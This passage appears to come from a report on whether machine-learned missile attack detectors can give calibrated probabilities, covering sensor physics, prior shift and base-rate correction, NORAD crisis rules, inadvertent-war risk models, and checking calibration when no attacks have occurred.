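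The guarantee depends on three conditions. A given reading must mean the same as before. The designers must know the weights, or estimate them well from many unlabelled readings. And the set-aside events must cover every kind of input that occurs in use, a requirement that *KMM-CP* (2026) also states. Weighting can make a few glare events count for more, but it can't correct for glare if the set-aside events include none.

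Researchers have also developed a version for unknown changes, which uses fixed weights. *JAWS* (2022) notes that this version's guaranteed coverage drops by a limited but generally nonzero amount. The limit depends on how much the data have changed, which is unknown in this case.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over all events. Because attacks are so rare, a detector could meet the 90% target and still miss every attack. To guarantee coverage of attacks, the designers would have to set a separate cutoff using only attack examples, and those examples would have to resemble real attacks.

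## What limits calibration in detectors of missile attack

No public study appears to have measured how well an operational attack detector is calibrated. The closest public evidence comes from software for detecting drones, wildfires, engine faults and painted targets. A missile launch gives off a much stronger signal than most things an image network has to find, and this difference partly determines how far that evidence, or the earlier tests on photographs, applies to missile warning.

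### How bright a launch is

An infrared satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, detects the plume, the column of hot exhaust behind a rocket. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (De Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the plume of an intercontinental missile would be about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's own noise. With the threshold set to let through one false alarm in a million checks, the chance of detection is practically 100%. The scores for "plume" and "noise" are about 780,000 standard deviations apart, compared with a separation (d′) of 4.65 for the hypothetical attack detector in the first section.

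These calculations are for student satellite designs and count only sensor noise, which would hardly matter for a target this bright. A sensor that checked a million pixels every ten seconds at that threshold would average 8,640 noise alarms a day. Designers could more than double the threshold, to ten times the noise. That would remove practically all of these alarms, and the plume would still be far above the threshold. The remaining false alarms would come from other bright sources, such as sunlight reflected off a lake, and from rockets that aren't part of an attack.

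The advantage shrinks once the engine stops. In the same model, the signal from the airframe of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, is only 7.8 times as strong as the noise. The sensor still detects the airframe 99.89% of the time, but it almost never detects a source a tenth as bright.

Physics also gives designers a way to check a detector's results. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes software that finds gas leaks in satellite images. A machine-learning model proposes possible leaks, and a physical model of how the gas transmits light then scores each one. The combination found 157 methane sources that earlier searches of two years of data had missed, and it far outperformed machine learning alone. A missile detector could similarly test whether a bright spot accelerates as a rocket must. This test would reject a reflection from a lake but not a satellite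 launch.

### Why an attack would look different from the training data

Developers have to simulate most of their examples of attacks, and the accuracy of a simulated exhaust plume depends on how well the simulation models the physics. Near the ground, unburnt fuel in the exhaust burns when it meets the air and makes the plume hotter, while water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb part of the plume's radiation. Higher up, the air is thinner, so the plume spreads out and the extra burning dies away. If the simulation models one of these effects incorrectly, the same error may appear in every simulated attack, and the detector could learn to treat it as a sign of attack.

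Test launches provide data on real plumes, but a test usually involves one missile and a known launch site. A large attack could involve hundreds of missiles from silos that have never fired one. Plumes from neighbouring silos might fall in the same pixel, and the software might confuse the missiles' tracks.

The combined signal might also be brighter than anything in the training data, which can cause odd errors. *Collection 2 Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) 375-m Active Fire Product* (Schroeder, Giglio and Hall, 2025) describes one such error in VIIRS, an imaging instrument used on three US satellites to detect wildfires. When a fire greatly exceeds the sensor's range, the digital reading wraps round, like an odometer passing its last number, and shows an abnormally low temperature. The fire software identifies these cases by checking a second infrared channel, but its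 designers had to know about the problem to add that check.

A new missile type can also change the signal. Solid fuel often leaves hot metal-oxide particles in the exhaust, which radiate differently from the gases of a liquid-fuelled engine. A faster-burning engine gives the satellite less time to collect readings.

New satellites give different readings of the same types of missile because their sensors differ in pixel size, wavelength and noise. In *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints*, Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues (2026) trained fire detectors for a group of nine commercial satellites. To save time, the software uses raw sensor numbers without converting them to standard physical units, which leaves it more exposed to noise and sensor faults. A detector trained this way could need new training data for a different sensor. Rötzer and colleagues measured how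 well their software finds fires but didn't measure its calibration.

Sun and cloud change from hour to hour. CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022) lists reflections from solar panels, ponds and clouds as possible causes of daytime false alarms. At night, high cloud tops near the line between day and night can still reflect sunlight into the sensor. Most accounts attribute the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 to sunlight on high clouds. Cloud can also hide a real missile early in its climb. With radar, the electrically charged upper atmosphere bends and delays the signals, and the echo from a warhead varies greatly with the angle of view.

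An opponent can exploit any of these weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of attacks in ordinary conditions and 20% when the sun is at a bad angle, which happens 1% of the time. If attacks came at random times, it would miss about 0.3% of them. An opponent who knew about the bad angle could wait for it, and the detector would then have a 20% chance of missing the attack. The 0.3% figure, though correct as an average, would be a poor guide for the crew in that case.

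### Infrared detection of drones

A drone study gives some evidence on how well infrared detection software can estimate its own errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes two detectors, one trained on infrared video and the other on visible-light video of the same drones. Each detector drew a box around the drone and estimated the uncertainty in the box's position. The researchers counted a box as a failure if it overlapped too little with the true one.

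Suttorp and colleagues tested those estimates using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. A score of 1 means that uncertainty always ranks failures above successes, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The visible-light detector scored 0.748, but the infrared detector scored only 0.560. The visible-light detector's average uncertainty was 0.025 for good boxes and 0.050 for bad ones, while the infrared detector's averages were 0.022 and 0.030.

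The gap was about the same for small, medium and large drones, so smaller targets in the infrared video don't explain it. Suttorp and colleagues think the more likely cause is that infrared images show less texture, though they didn't test this. The infrared detector's uncertainty about whether the object was a drone still predicted misplaced boxes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.757.

The detector's calibration also got worse when conditions changed. Expected calibration error rose from 2.1% on the validation videos to 8.2% on the test videos. It reached 21.8% in the hardest cases of thermal crossover, when a drone and its background are nearly the same temperature and the contrast between them disappears.

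Suttorp and colleagues warn that even the good figures may be too optimistic, because about 99% of the infrared frames contained a drone. They recommend also checking performance on frames without one.

Those empty frames also show that combining sensors can increase false alarms. The infrared detector wrongly reported a drone in 11% of the test videos, the visible-light detector in 6%, and the combined system in 31%. The combined system ignored any sensor that found nothing, so one sensor's false detection could determine the result. This helped it find more of the real drones. But a warning system built that way would ignore the evidence against an attack when a radar that should have seen any missile detected none.

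The study used infrared, as missile warning does, but its targets were very different. A typical drone in these videos covered 48 by 28 pixels and was sometimes no warmer than its background. A missile plume seen from orbit may fill only a few pixels, but it is intensely hot. The poor result for position is therefore a reason to test whether missile warning software reports low confidence when its estimates of location and direction are bad, as they were for the North Korean launch in 2022. It isn't evidence that satellites would have trouble noticing a launch.

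### Faults in a space launcher

Rocket engineers face a similar shortage of real failures. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) built software to detect faults in the electric motors that move a launcher's engine valves. They trained it entirely on simulated data, in which 75% of the samples were faulty. On test data with the same mix, the software's calibration error was between 1% and 5%, depending on the recalibration method and the number of bins.

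In a final simulated test, only 14% of the samples had faults, and the calibration error rose to between 40% and 44%. Recalibrating on data with the original share of faults hardly helped. If nothing but that share had changed, an output of 75% should have been 14%. Correcting the outputs requires knowing the new share, which Basora and colleagues think would be hard to estimate in practice.

When the researchers removed one kind of valve movement from the final test, the share of faults returned to its original level and calibration was good again. This supports their explanation that the change in the share of faults had worsened calibration, but doesn't settle it, because that movement had also caused most of the false alarms. The false alarm rate had risen from 3% to 6%, which a change in the share of faults can't cause by itself. That rise may have been chance, since the first test produced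 only two false alarms.

The test also shows that calibration can be seriously wrong in one bin even when the average error is low. On the original mix, one recalibration method reduced the average error to 0.8%, but the stated probability in the worst bin was still 57 percentage points from the observed frequency.

When a missile attack detector is trained on simulated data, whoever builds the training set chooses how many of its examples are attacks. Unless someone corrects for that choice, the share of attacks in the training set becomes the base rate behind the detector's confidence percentages.

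### Painted targets under different skies

Ries, Adams and Zollweg, of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested a detector under atmospheres that were not in its training data. Their *Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images* (2023) uses a simulated aerial view of part of Rochester, New York, with green discs hidden among houses and trees. A hyperspectral sensor records each pixel in many narrow wavelength bands, here 211, which helps to identify materials. The researchers trained the detector on half of one scene, at noon under a mid-latitude summer atmosphere, and tested it on nine scenes with three atmospheres and three times of day.

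The detector was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for its weights. For each pixel, it therefore gives a range of target probabilities as well as an average. A result counted as high-confidence if there was at least an 80% chance that the target probability was below 20% or above 80%.

Ries and colleagues trained the same network with a slow sampling method that took 21 minutes and a fast approximation that took four seconds. The slow version gave high-confidence results for far fewer pixels under the tropical atmosphere, as a cautious detector should in unfamiliar conditions. The fast version's share of high-confidence pixels hardly changed from one atmosphere to another. They say that neither version's share shows whether the confidence was justified, and they leave that question to future work.

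The training method also affected detection. Among high-confidence pixels in which a disc filled about a fifth of the area, the slow version found 95% of targets and the fast version found 25%, both at a 5% false alarm rate. A buyer who knew only the network's design could not have predicted that difference.

Ries and colleagues warn that a prediction of 99% can come with a 90% interval running from 1% to 99.9%. This can happen if the 99% is one network's best guess, but not if it is the average over the whole range of possible values. An interval that wide puts at least a 5% chance on probabilities of 1% or less, which would pull the average down to about 95% or lower. Averaging therefore removes some false certainty before the crew sees the number. The interval is still useful because it shows the crew how much the estimate depends on what the network failed to learn.

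### When a confidence label changes meaning at night

Fixed confidence categories can also depend on conditions. The VIIRS fire product labels each detection as low, nominal or high confidence. *Systematic Absence of Low-Confidence Nighttime Fire Detections in VIIRS Active Fire Product* (Dhage, 2025) counted the labels on 21.5 million detections from January 2023 to January 2024.

| Label | Share of daytime detections | Share of night-time detections |
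|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.0% | 0% |
| Nominal | 77.2% | 98.9% |
| High | 6.7% | 1.1% |

None of the six million night-time detections had a low-confidence label. NASA's *VIIRS I-Band 375 m Active Fire Data* explains why. Low-confidence detections at night occur only around the South Atlantic Magnetic Anomaly, where the sensor can give false temperature readings, and NASA removes them from the near-real-time data. Dhage calls the pattern undocumented, but NASA had published this explanation by December 2020. According to the product's user guide, the software relabels such suspect pixels as land or water in the archive, although a few may be real fires.

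Dhage is right that users could misread the labels. Low labels are absent at night because of a filter, so their absence isn't evidence that night-time detections are more reliable. The detection rules also differ between day and night. According to Schroeder and colleagues, a pixel normally has to read above 52°C to become a candidate by day, but only above 22°C at night, when the sun isn't heating the ground or reflecting off it. In Dhage's data, the average nominal detection was about 68°C by day and 39°C at night.

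The labels also describe the signal more than the chance of a fire. "High" means the fire was hot enough to saturate the sensor. Someone has to compare the labels with what was really there to learn how often they are right. *The New VIIRS 375 m active fire detection data product* (Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) reports an initial assessment in which false detections made up under 1.2% of nominal pixels, though the rate varied.

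A warning crew could misread a "high confidence" label if the software applied different rules by day and night or removed doubtful tracks before anyone saw them. The software's designers would need to publish those rules and check each label's accuracy separately for the main conditions in which crews use it.

### Recognising a missile and recognising an attack

Missile plumes are bright, so there is good reason to expect detectors to perform better than in most image tasks, but mainly at judging whether a missile is real. Real launches happen regularly, and developers can compare the detector's results with them. Physical laws also limit what a rocket can do, so software can check a detection in more ways than it could check an object in an ordinary photograph.

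An attack is hard to recognise from plume measurements, because a missile on a test flight and one carrying a warhead to a city can produce the same plume. During the Soviet exercise of March 1980, a detector could correctly have reported a 99.9% chance of a real launch, but no improvement in the plume measurements would have shown that the launch was part of an exercise.

Designers could reduce the problem by reporting the two probabilities separately. Good results on real launches would then support the first without making the second, which would still depend on simulated attacks, seem more reliable than it is.

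## How a crisis changes the probability behind the same alarm

An attack is more likely during a confrontation between nuclear powers than on a quiet day, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. How much more likely depends on the base rate of attacks, and a detector's percentages are right only for the base rate in its training data. If only the base rate has changed since training, which is called a prior shift, a percentage can be corrected by converting it to odds, dividing by the odds of an attack in the training data, and multiplying by the odds under the current base rate.

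### Correcting the percentage

Bayes' rule applies to the training data as well as to the events a crew meets in use:

stated odds = odds of attack in the training data × likelihood ratio

current odds = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the same in both lines as long as attacks and non-attacks still look to the sensors as they did in training. Dividing the stated odds by the training odds recovers it, so:

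current odds = (stated odds ÷ training odds) × odds of attack before the alarm

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes. This version multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Developers may well train a detector on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, because it would learn very little from data with one attack per million examples. The training odds are then 1 to 1, and an output of "99%" means odds of 99 to 1. If the real base rate is one attack per million events, the corrected probability of an attack is about 1 in 10,000. It rises to 9% at a base rate of one in a thousand and to 50% at one in a hundred. If the training set had held three attacks for every non-attack, the same "99%" would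 mean a probability of only 25% at a base rate of one in a hundred.

Small errors in a confidence figure near 100% greatly change the chance of attack. A screen that rounds to whole numbers shows "99%" for anything between 98.5% and 99.5%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the chance of attack is 6% at the low end of that range and 17% at the high end. Overconfidence causes a larger error. If only 95% of the events labelled "99%" in a balanced test are attacks, the likelihood ratio is 19 instead of 99, and the chance of attack at the same base rate is 2% instead of 9%.

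### When the evidence gets worse too

A crisis probably changes more than the base rate. Armies hold exercises and fire real missiles, as Soviet forces did in March 1980, and an opponent may jam sensors. Commanders may also lower the alarm threshold. In the bell-curve example, lowering it until the detector caught 99.9% of attacks raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 5.9%.

The table compares false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, on the assumption that the detector still flags 99% of attacks. At 5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.05, or about 20.

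| Base rate | Chance of attack if 1% of non-attacks set off the alarm | Chance of attack if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| One in a thousand | 9% | 2% |
| One in a hundred | 50% | 17% |

The screen would show "99%" in all six cases. An alarm in a crisis is still far more likely to be real than one in peacetime, but a crew that corrected only for the base rate would put the chance of a real attack at 50% when it was actually 17%. Engineers can work out the new likelihood ratio in advance if a commander has lowered the threshold, but not for an exercise or a kind of jamming that nobody has seen before.

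### Estimating the base rate from new events

Statisticians can estimate a new base rate from events before anyone knows what those events really were. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a pneumonia detector to introduce the problem. For months the detector flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays, and then one week in January it flags 5%. Since the software is the same, the patient population must have changed.

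If the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate are known from the training data, the share it flags reveals the share who are ill. For two classes, the calculation is:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks. If it flags 3% of a new batch of events, the estimated base rate of attacks is 2/98, or about 2%. This calculation is called the confusion-matrix method, after the table of right and wrong classifications that supplies the two rates. Lipton and colleagues proved that its estimates approach the true base rate as data accumulate, even if the detector isn't calibrated, provided that each class looks the same as in training, the training data include every class that now occurs, and the detector can tell the classes apart.

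Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, based on a general procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM), which uses the detector's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct every new event's probability for that base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and take the average as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

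They tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small network on 500 examples of each class, then applied it to batches of 1,000 with different mixes. When the true base rate was 10%, the EM estimates averaged 14.7% over ten runs and the confusion matrix estimates averaged 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true base rate. A statistical test for whether the mix had changed detected every change and raised no false alarms.

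EM needs calibrated probabilities, which neural networks often lack. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) therefore recalibrated their networks before running EM. Ordinary temperature scaling could still leave a network's average probability for a class consistently too high or too low, so they added an adjustable constant for each class, which removed most of that bias. With this correction, EM did better than the confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, photographs and scans for diabetic eye disease. Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the quantity EM maximises has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck.

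More recent methods still assume that each class looks as it did in training. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better results than EM on two sets of small images, but its method also depends on this assumption.

### Why these methods fail before the first attack

Both methods estimate the share of attacks among recent events, but the crew needs the chance that the next event is an attack. A clinic in an outbreak sees new patients every day, and some of them are ill, so its recent cases reflect the higher risk. A warning centre in a crisis sees no attacks until the first one. Its share of attacks is therefore zero the day before a war, as it is in a year when nobody is planning one. The chance that the next event is an attack can rise a thousandfold while that share stays at zero.

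Even zero attacks in a year leaves the base rate uncertain. With the 200 ambiguous events a year assumed earlier, a year without an attack is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a base rate of up to 1.5% per event. The probability of an attack given an alarm could then be anywhere from practically zero to 60%.

A rise in false alarms causes the opposite error. If a crisis raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% and there are no attacks, the formula above counts the extra alarms as attacks and gives a base rate of 4%. A detector corrected with that figure would report an 81% chance of attack for each false alarm.

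A small batch makes the problem worse. Thirty days would produce about 16 ambiguous events. If one of them sets off a false alarm, the formula gives a base rate of 5.4%, and the corrected chance that the alarm is real is 85%. This calculation is circular because it uses the alarm to estimate the base rate, then uses that base rate as a reason to believe the alarm.

*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) addresses small samples by calculating a range of possible base rates instead of one estimate. It shows that with only 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, prediction sets built on a single estimate can contain the truth much less often than the promised 90% of the time. A range reflects the uncertainty better but is not much use to a crew. For one alarm in 16 events, a standard 95% interval for the base rate runs from zero to about 30%, so the chance of attack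 given an alarm could be anywhere from almost zero to 98%.

Such methods also adapt too slowly for a crisis, when an ultimatum could change the base rate of attack within an afternoon. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that they typically need a batch of new examples and don't handle a base rate that changes continuously.

Medicine offers a partial parallel. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), one group of patients had been labelled under a standard that had no category for one of the tumour classes. None of the estimation and detection procedures tested could reveal this from the data, so the researchers had to take the correction from the group's documentation. The missing information about missile attack also has to come from outside the detector's data.

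### Setting the base rate by judgement

That leaves intelligence reports and human judgement, and judgements of nuclear risk differ widely. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging "from zero to certainty". Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk to Russian roulette. He judges that the world pulled the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year while the war continued. A fifteenfold increase in risk would raise the probability that the hypothetical detector's peacetime alarm is real only from 0.01% to 0.15%. The odds of attack would have to rise a thousandfold for that probability to reach 9%.

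Analysts would naturally estimate the chance of attack over a period, but the correction needs the chance per event, so they also have to convert one to the other. If they put the chance of an attack in the next 30 days at 1% and expect 16 ambiguous events, the base rate is about 1 in 1,600 per event, and an alarm means about a 6% chance of attack. If the crisis produces about five times as many ambiguous events, the same 1% is spread over 82 events, and an alarm means only a 1.2% chance of attack.

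People who start with a badly mistaken belief can take a long time to correct it, even if they reason well. Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* quotes an essay by Bruce Blair, who applied Bayes' rule to intelligence work and found that it typically takes "ten or twenty successive reviews" for beliefs to match reality. This is plausible, because if each new report doubles the odds, it takes twenty reports to get from one in a million to an even chance. An intelligence staff might get through that many in a crisis lasting weeks, but a warning crew has minutes. Blair also thought it understandable that leaders with a strong initial belief in Iraq's weapons would keep that belief. A leader already convinced that war is coming might similarly hold to that belief when judging a single alarm.

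Designers could avoid choosing a base rate by preparing for the least favourable one, which Saerens and colleagues call the min-max criterion. It sets the threshold to minimise the worst possible average loss. With the harms assumed earlier for bombers, 10 units for dispersing them needlessly and 990 for failing to disperse them before an attack, the hypothetical detector would have to flag about 7% of non-attacks. Bombers would disperse needlessly about fourteen times a year, because the threshold would be set as though one ambiguous event in three were an attack. That is too many false alarms to accept just to avoid estimating the base rate.

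### NORAD's two-out-of-three rule

NORAD once used judgement in its assessments without assigning figures to it. Barrett and colleagues quote a rule from Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that gave strategic intelligence the same weight as infrared or radar. High confidence required two positive indications. In a crisis, intelligence already supplied one, so a positive indication from one sensor was enough. An unexplained sensor outage could also count as a positive indication. Blair drew on discussions with US and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers.

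Giving intelligence the same weight as a radar alarm is a strong assumption. In the earlier example, a radar alarm multiplied the odds of attack by 990, so equal weight is justified only if the crisis has raised the odds by about as much, from one in a million to one in a thousand. An infrared alarm would then mean a 9% chance of attack, the same as infrared and radar alarms together in peacetime. In a milder crisis, intelligence might still count as positive, and the rule would then give it far too much weight.

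If one alarm is enough during a crisis, crews also lose the protection of waiting for a second sensor. Marsh estimates one double false alarm in 19,467 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 240,000 in any 30 days. When one alarm is enough, Marsh's rate of one false alarm a year implies about an 8% chance of a false high-confidence report in the same period.

Single sensors have caused false alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. In a crisis, the radar report and the tension would together have met Blair's description of high confidence.

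Soviet and Russian crisis procedures also reportedly allowed a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone. According to an account that Barrett and colleagues cite, the criteria for identifying targets could then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time somewhat longer. This is a better way to relax the rule because a stricter test gives the one remaining sensor a higher likelihood ratio, though it takes longer.

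### A risk model with calm and crisis

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate how much these crisis rules matter. They modelled the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. In calm periods, a false alarm has to reach a threat assessment conference, then a missile attack conference that includes the president, and then the president has to order a launch. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm from one sensor can also reach the president if the crew can't explain it in time. They assume that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution:

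chance that an alarm is still unexplained = e^(−decision time / average time to explain an alarm)

The most likely estimate of the average time needed to explain an alarm is 3.5 minutes. At that average, only 0.3% of alarms would remain unexplained after about 20 minutes, the central estimate of the time available to decide on an apparent attack by land-based missiles. About 40% would remain unexplained after 3.25 minutes, the central estimate for submarine-launched missiles.

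The false alarm figures come from NORAD's record for 1977 to 1983. Each of those years had 43 to 255 low-level conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. The model's most likely value for the chance of a US-Russian crisis is 2% a year, based on one crisis in 50 years, the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the model, a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs from these ranges.

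| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Crises account for about half the average risk, although the inputs imply that they last only about 14 hours in an average year, so the risk per hour is several hundred times higher in a crisis. Moving the submarines cuts the median for crises alone by a factor of ten because it gives crews more time to explain an alarm.

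Every alarm in this model is false, so the higher chance of a real attack in a crisis does not affect the result. The model measures the downside of believing alarms more readily. Estimating the benefit, a better chance of responding to a real attack, would require a separate calculation like those above.

The extra risk in a crisis also depends on how likely a leader is to launch in response to a false alarm, which nobody knows. Barrett and colleagues found one case of a leader considering a nuclear response to a false alarm, in Russia in 1995 after Norway launched a research rocket. From that case, their method gives an average one-in-three chance that a leader would launch in calm times. They had no case from a crisis, so they treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. If the true figure for a crisis were 5%, the crisis part of the average risk would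 fall by about nine-tenths. The model also keeps the false alarm rate constant, although a crisis might well raise it.

They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure. The historical record is only a weak check, because 37 years without a mistaken launch would rule out only annual probabilities above 8%, at 95% confidence.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, put the chance that a long crisis would produce a false alarm bad enough to set off a nuclear strike at about 50%. This estimate relies on NORAD's false alarm data and assumes that the superpowers adopt launch on warning in a crisis, which Wallace and colleagues thought both sides believed they would have to do. It doesn't include the chance that a crisis occurs.

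The two estimates are closer than they look. A 2% annual chance of a crisis, a 50% chance of a serious false alarm and a 50% chance that a leader launches multiply to a 0.5% chance of a launch each year, which lies between Barrett and colleagues' median and mean for crises alone. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from Wallace and colleagues and based their explanation times partly on the same work.

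Blair and Steinbruner (1991) argued in *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability* that the safety standards developed for improbable disasters such as reactor meltdowns had been applied only to peacetime nuclear operations and not to an advanced crisis.

### Who should count the crisis

A machine-learned detector could report a posterior probability, which includes the current base rate, or only a likelihood ratio. A posterior can be compared directly with the threshold for calling a conference or dispersing bombers. But the same sensor reading could show as 0.01% one day and 9% the next if someone raised the base rate overnight, and a crew that saw only the posterior couldn't tell whether the sensor data or the political situation had changed.

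A likelihood ratio depends only on the evidence, not the base rate, so engineers can estimate it from simulated attacks and real non-attacks without guessing how likely war is. But someone has to combine it with a base rate under pressure, and a ratio of 99 is easy to mistake for a 99% probability.

Confusion is worst when the crew doesn't know whether the software has already allowed for the crisis. In this table, the crisis has raised the base rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99.

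| Who allows for the crisis | Probability the crew believes |
|---|---|
| Neither the software nor the crew | 0.01% |
| Only one of them | 9% |
| Both | 99% |

Counting the crisis twice multiplies the odds of an attack by a thousand twice. Few officers would do this calculation explicitly, but one who saw 9% and thought "and we're on the brink of war" would be making the same mistake informally. NORAD's old rule could even make this mistake part of official procedure, because if a posterior that already included the crisis counted as the infrared report, strategic intelligence about the crisis would count again as the second positive indication.

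Showing the base rate, the likelihood ratio and the resulting probability side by side would make this harder to do by accident. The display could also show who set the base rate and when. The intelligence staff should set it before any alarm sounds, since the alarm could influence a later estimate. They would also have to leave out any earlier report from the same satellite that shared a cause with the new alarm, such as glare that had persisted all morning. Blum and Paté-Cornell allow for such correlated signals in their warning model, but somebody in the warning centre would first have to notice that the two reports were connected.

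## Can calibration be checked when almost no real attacks exist?

Engineers normally check calibration by comparing a detector's output probabilities with what happened. They can't do this for a nuclear missile attack on the United States, because there has never been one. A long record without attacks puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be, but that limit is far too high to determine the figures a warning crew would need.

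### What a record with no attacks can show

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result. If each trial has a probability p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

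upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In one example, a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate.

Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one ambiguous event in a million is an attack requires about three million events, none of them an attack. At the 200 events a year assumed earlier, that would take 15,000 years. Lowering the confidence level to 90% would shorten this to about 11,500 years.

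The upper limit, 3/n, is also a poor estimate of the true rate. Drug regulators use it to assign a frequency to some side effects that nobody saw in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make those side effects look more common than they are.

Marsh gives NORAD's own counts for seven years, none of which included an attack.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
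|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

With 999 possible threats and no attack, the upper limit on the share of attacks is about 0.3%. If the hypothetical detector from earlier, with its likelihood ratio of 99, sounded during such an event, the chance of attack could be anywhere from almost zero to 23%.

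The seven-year record can't show whether one possible threat in a thousand is an attack or only one in a million. At the higher rate, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no attacks among 999 possible threats. At the lower rate, that chance would be 99.9%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of less than three, but the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is 9% at the higher rate and 0.01% at the lower one.

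Adding more events helps less than it seems to. Including the 17,796 routine conferences would give an upper limit of about 1 in 5,900, but Marsh leaves them out of the analysis of false alarms, and they provide little evidence about the doubtful events that a crew finds hard to judge. If conferences on possible threats had continued at the same average rate until 2026, there would have been about 7,000, giving an upper limit of about 1 in 2,400.

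### Why the conferences are weaker evidence than 999 trials

Carter and Woolson's formula requires independent trials that all have the same probability, and NORAD's conferences meet neither condition. The number of conferences rose sixfold in seven years, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. None of these changes made an attack more likely, so the chance that any one conference concerned an attack probably fell as the number rose.

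The rules for threat assessment conferences changed too. In all six cases, the sensor site reported no threat. By 1985, according to Marsh, NORAD's commander would probably have stopped at that point. The zeros after 1980 may partly reflect the new rules.

The conferences in any one year also shared the same political background. If Soviet leaders did not intend to attack in 1982, that year's 218 conferences are closer to one observation of Soviet intentions than to 218 independent ones.

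There is least evidence for crises, when the figure would matter most. Barrett and colleagues list three times when US forces went to DEFCON 3 or a higher state of alert: the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. None fell between 1977 and 1983, although Soviet forces were on heightened alert for parts of the early 1980s. Even if ten of the 999 conferences had occurred during a serious crisis, the upper limit on the share of attacks among crisis events would be 26%.

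### How a good average hides bad alarms

Expected calibration error is an average over all events, so the rare ones that set off an alarm hardly affect it. Suppose a test contains a million ambiguous events and one attack. A program that always reports a zero chance of attack can never warn anyone, but its calibration error is only 0.0001 percentage points, which is nearly perfect.

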